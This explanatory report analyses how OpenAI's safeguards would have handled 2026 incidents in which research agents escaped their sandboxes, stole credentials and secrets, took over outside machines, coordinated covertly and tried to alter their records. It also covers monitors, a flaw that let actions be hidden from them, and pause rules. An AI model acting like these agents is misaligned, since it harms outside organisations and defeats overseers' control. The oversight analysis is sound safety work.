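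Each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the address. If Hugging Face already had it when OpenAI first made contact on 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner by comparing technical details that day.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a separate system reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's monitors also examine the model's actions, because a command that looks harmless alone may be part of an attack. They look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards.

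The method suited the July agents unusually well, because they wrote openly about cheating and their known attempts to alter their own records did not affect the monitors' logs.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring system as having two stages. In the first, small programs called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal calculations each time it produces a token. When a classifier finds something suspicious, automated investigators carry out a more thorough check of the reasoning, the actions and the order of events.

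OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. In August, monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had extended it to all use of Astra with tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking abilities. By 18 November, it covered every internal deployment that used tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

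A monitor that covers so much activity can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 20,000 agents act out of scope, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive 95 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so only about a third of the alerts would be correct. Staff who grew used to dismissing alerts could repeat the mistake of 27 June.

A monitor has more chances to catch a group of agents than a single agent. If it had a 20 per cent chance of catching each agent acting outside its scope, and its misses were independent, it would catch at least one of ten such agents 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That alert could then lead staff to the whole group. But copies of one model tend to reason alike, so a monitor that misses one may well miss the others.

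OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Agents returned to the internet early on 8 July and first obtained files from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, so the claim would be true if the alert came at any time up to early on 10 July. By then agents had taken over the machine on Modal, so an alert could have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late to protect others.

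### Production instructions and reviewing models

OpenAI also looked at safeguards that its customers' agents have and the July agents lacked. One is the standing instructions in Codex, its coding product, which tell the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In the company's preliminary tests on ExploitGym, replacing the simpler instructions for research models with the production instructions and harness could cut the rate at which agents compromised outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

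It is not entirely clear which product OpenAI tested. One passage of its report refers to ChatGPT's harness and instructions, and another refers to Codex's. OpenAI also says the rate "can" fall this far, which leaves open how much it fell in other versions of the test.

OpenAI does not give the number of runs, and measuring a drop of this size takes many. When researchers see no cases in a set of runs, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If 10 per cent of agents compromised outside systems under the simpler instructions, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.1 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a case to be confident that the rate was that low.

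The result is still encouraging, because instructions are easy and quick to change. Tests of hacking ability may not be able to use all of them, since instructions that discourage hacking would also hide how well a model can hack. An instruction to attack only the assigned target would interfere much less with these tests.

Codex also has an optional "auto-review" mode. When an agent requests an action that needs extra permission, a second model reviews the request first and can block the action or prompt the user to confirm it. Monitoring, by comparison, may raise an alert only after an agent has acted.

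OpenAI ran the reviewing model on records from the July attack and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. An attack needs many steps, so catching most of them could be enough to stop it, but only if a flag has consequences. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions, its misses are independent, and the first catch ends the run, an agent that needs five such actions would complete them only once in 100,000 runs. The protection is much weaker if the reviewer blocks one action and lets the run continue, because the agent can keep trying.

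The choice of which actions to review also matters. In May, agents left their first notes on the package service using a login that OpenAI had given them, so a reviewer that examined only requests for extra permission might never have seen them.

### Replays and live trials

The monitor and the reviewing model were tested on a recording of an attack that OpenAI already understood. Because the recorded agent cannot respond to the safeguard, these tests don't show whether a live agent would stop after a block, ask for help or try something else.

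OpenAI had also improved its monitors' ability to recognise the July behaviour before it made its claim. A monitor adjusted to detect a known attack should do well on that attack, even if it would miss others. Replaying only the attack also can't measure the false-alarm rate, which requires testing the monitor on thousands of ordinary runs.

A replay also does not test how staff respond to alerts. The people who received the alert on 27 June understood much of what was happening and let it continue. If a monitor caught 99 per cent of dangerous activity but staff wrongly allowed half of the detected cases to continue, only about half of the dangerous activity would be stopped.

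The test of production instructions is stronger in one respect, because OpenAI compared how agents behaved with and without the instructions. But the test was preliminary, OpenAI sells the product, and it does not report whether the agents could communicate with each other. This matters because in July, agents that had hesitated went ahead after hearing from other agents.

A better trial would put new agents in a closed copy of the research environment with the safeguards running. Outsiders would choose the tasks, and the staff on call would not know when a staged attack was coming. Researchers could count the attacks that staff stopped in time, the attacks they missed and the harmless runs they interrupted.

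OpenAI came closer to this when it attacked its own defences before resuming training in October. These tests involved live agents, and the company says they provided evidence about its monitors. However, an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026). Neither group had verified OpenAI's fixes.

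### Models whose reasoning is harder to monitor

Monitoring is limited by the evidence a model leaves. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that states its intention to cheat in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

OpenAI reported in its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. This is the main limitation of the July evidence. OpenAI's claim that it would have had more than a day's warning is about agents that explained themselves at length, so it may not hold for Astra.

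When a model's written reasoning does not reliably show its intentions, a monitor can still examine its actions, and activation classifiers do not depend on what it writes. But actions alone often do not show the model's purpose, especially in a hacking test. OpenAI says it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A developer that finds a decline early can change the training or restrict the model before employees depend on it.

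### Stopping runs

On 19 July, the security alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Agents did much of that day's worst damage in between. They read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of a host machine and created an administrator account.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a concern. The most serious alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever receives the page may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

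Under the rule, a case that staff are unsure about should now stop unless they can show that it is harmless. In June, such cases continued unless somebody found a reason to stop them.

The limits allow about an hour from detection to pause. On 19 July, a pause by 13:03 would have come 1 hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. But fast agents can do a lot in an hour. On 26 June, they created new administrator accounts within 22 minutes of gaining administrator rights, and on 11 July stolen Hugging Face credentials were on the message board after 26 minutes. Against attacks this fast, staff need both alerts and controls that block actions automatically.

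According to OpenAI's report, staff decide whether to pause the work when problems are unresolved. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the pause would be automatic. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end a test when nobody responds to an alert.

OpenAI was also developing tools to stop many runs at once, selected by type of work, type of agent or test. Ending one run does little when hundreds of others can use the same discovery. Staff also have to prevent new runs from starting, which OpenAI did on 20 July by disabling launches of the ExploitGym test.

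Finding every copy of a model can take longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal research model's family had stopped. On 29 July, they found another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) still in light use. A shutdown tool therefore depends on an accurate list of what is running.

OpenAI is also writing rules on what behaviour staff must report and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. Its examples of warning signs include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary, both of which had appeared by 26 May.

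### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI had paused an internal model trained for long tasks before it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. The company withdrew access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack.

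Further pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and start | What stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after 20 July | Research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet with tools | OpenAI restored some of it after separate reviews; much was still paused in mid-August |
| Anthropic, 23 July | Cybersecurity tests | Anthropic later set stricter rules for outside testers |
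| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Both resumed on 1 October |

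OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted.

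The August pause did not prevent the escape on 20 September. OpenAI then paused training for 11 days and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A pause limits the danger only while it lasts, so the conditions for ending it matter more than its length. OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. It also bears the cost of waiting, which gives it a reason to restart early. However, it has shown that it will accept some delay. In November it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

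### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Outside evaluators can check a developer's judgement if they have enough access. METR and Redwood Research had the July transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

Such reviews also depend on the developer's consent. Public authorities can subpoena a company's records without it, but they normally do so after something has gone wrong. Fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details of the incident, and Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reports.

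Reviewing past records can still help people who do not know that an agent affected them. The Straits Times reported that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This shows how much activity a broader review can uncover, though the agents did not necessarily break into all of those organisations.

Safety cases are meant to make the scrutiny happen earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) covers the stage before deployment, when the July agents and the internal research model caused most of the trouble.

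For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent can seriously harm an outside system. The developer would have to support it with narrower claims that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that monitors will detect an attempt to find one, and that staff will stop the run in time. Each claim would need its own evidence, and a reviewer could reject the case if any necessary part was missing.

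If OpenAI had needed such a case before it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, it could have pointed to the repaired package service and the removal of the shared login. It would have had much more trouble showing that agents could no longer communicate, because the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board. A reviewer might have revealed that gap by asking why agents had taken over the service.

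A safety case can also give false confidence. Its writers may overlook a danger, and a neat argument can hide weak evidence. Reviewers therefore need enough independence and technical knowledge to look for missing claims as well as check the stated ones.

OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During research it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations. An outside evaluator with access to the full safety case could at least tell the board, or the public, when leaders had rejected one.
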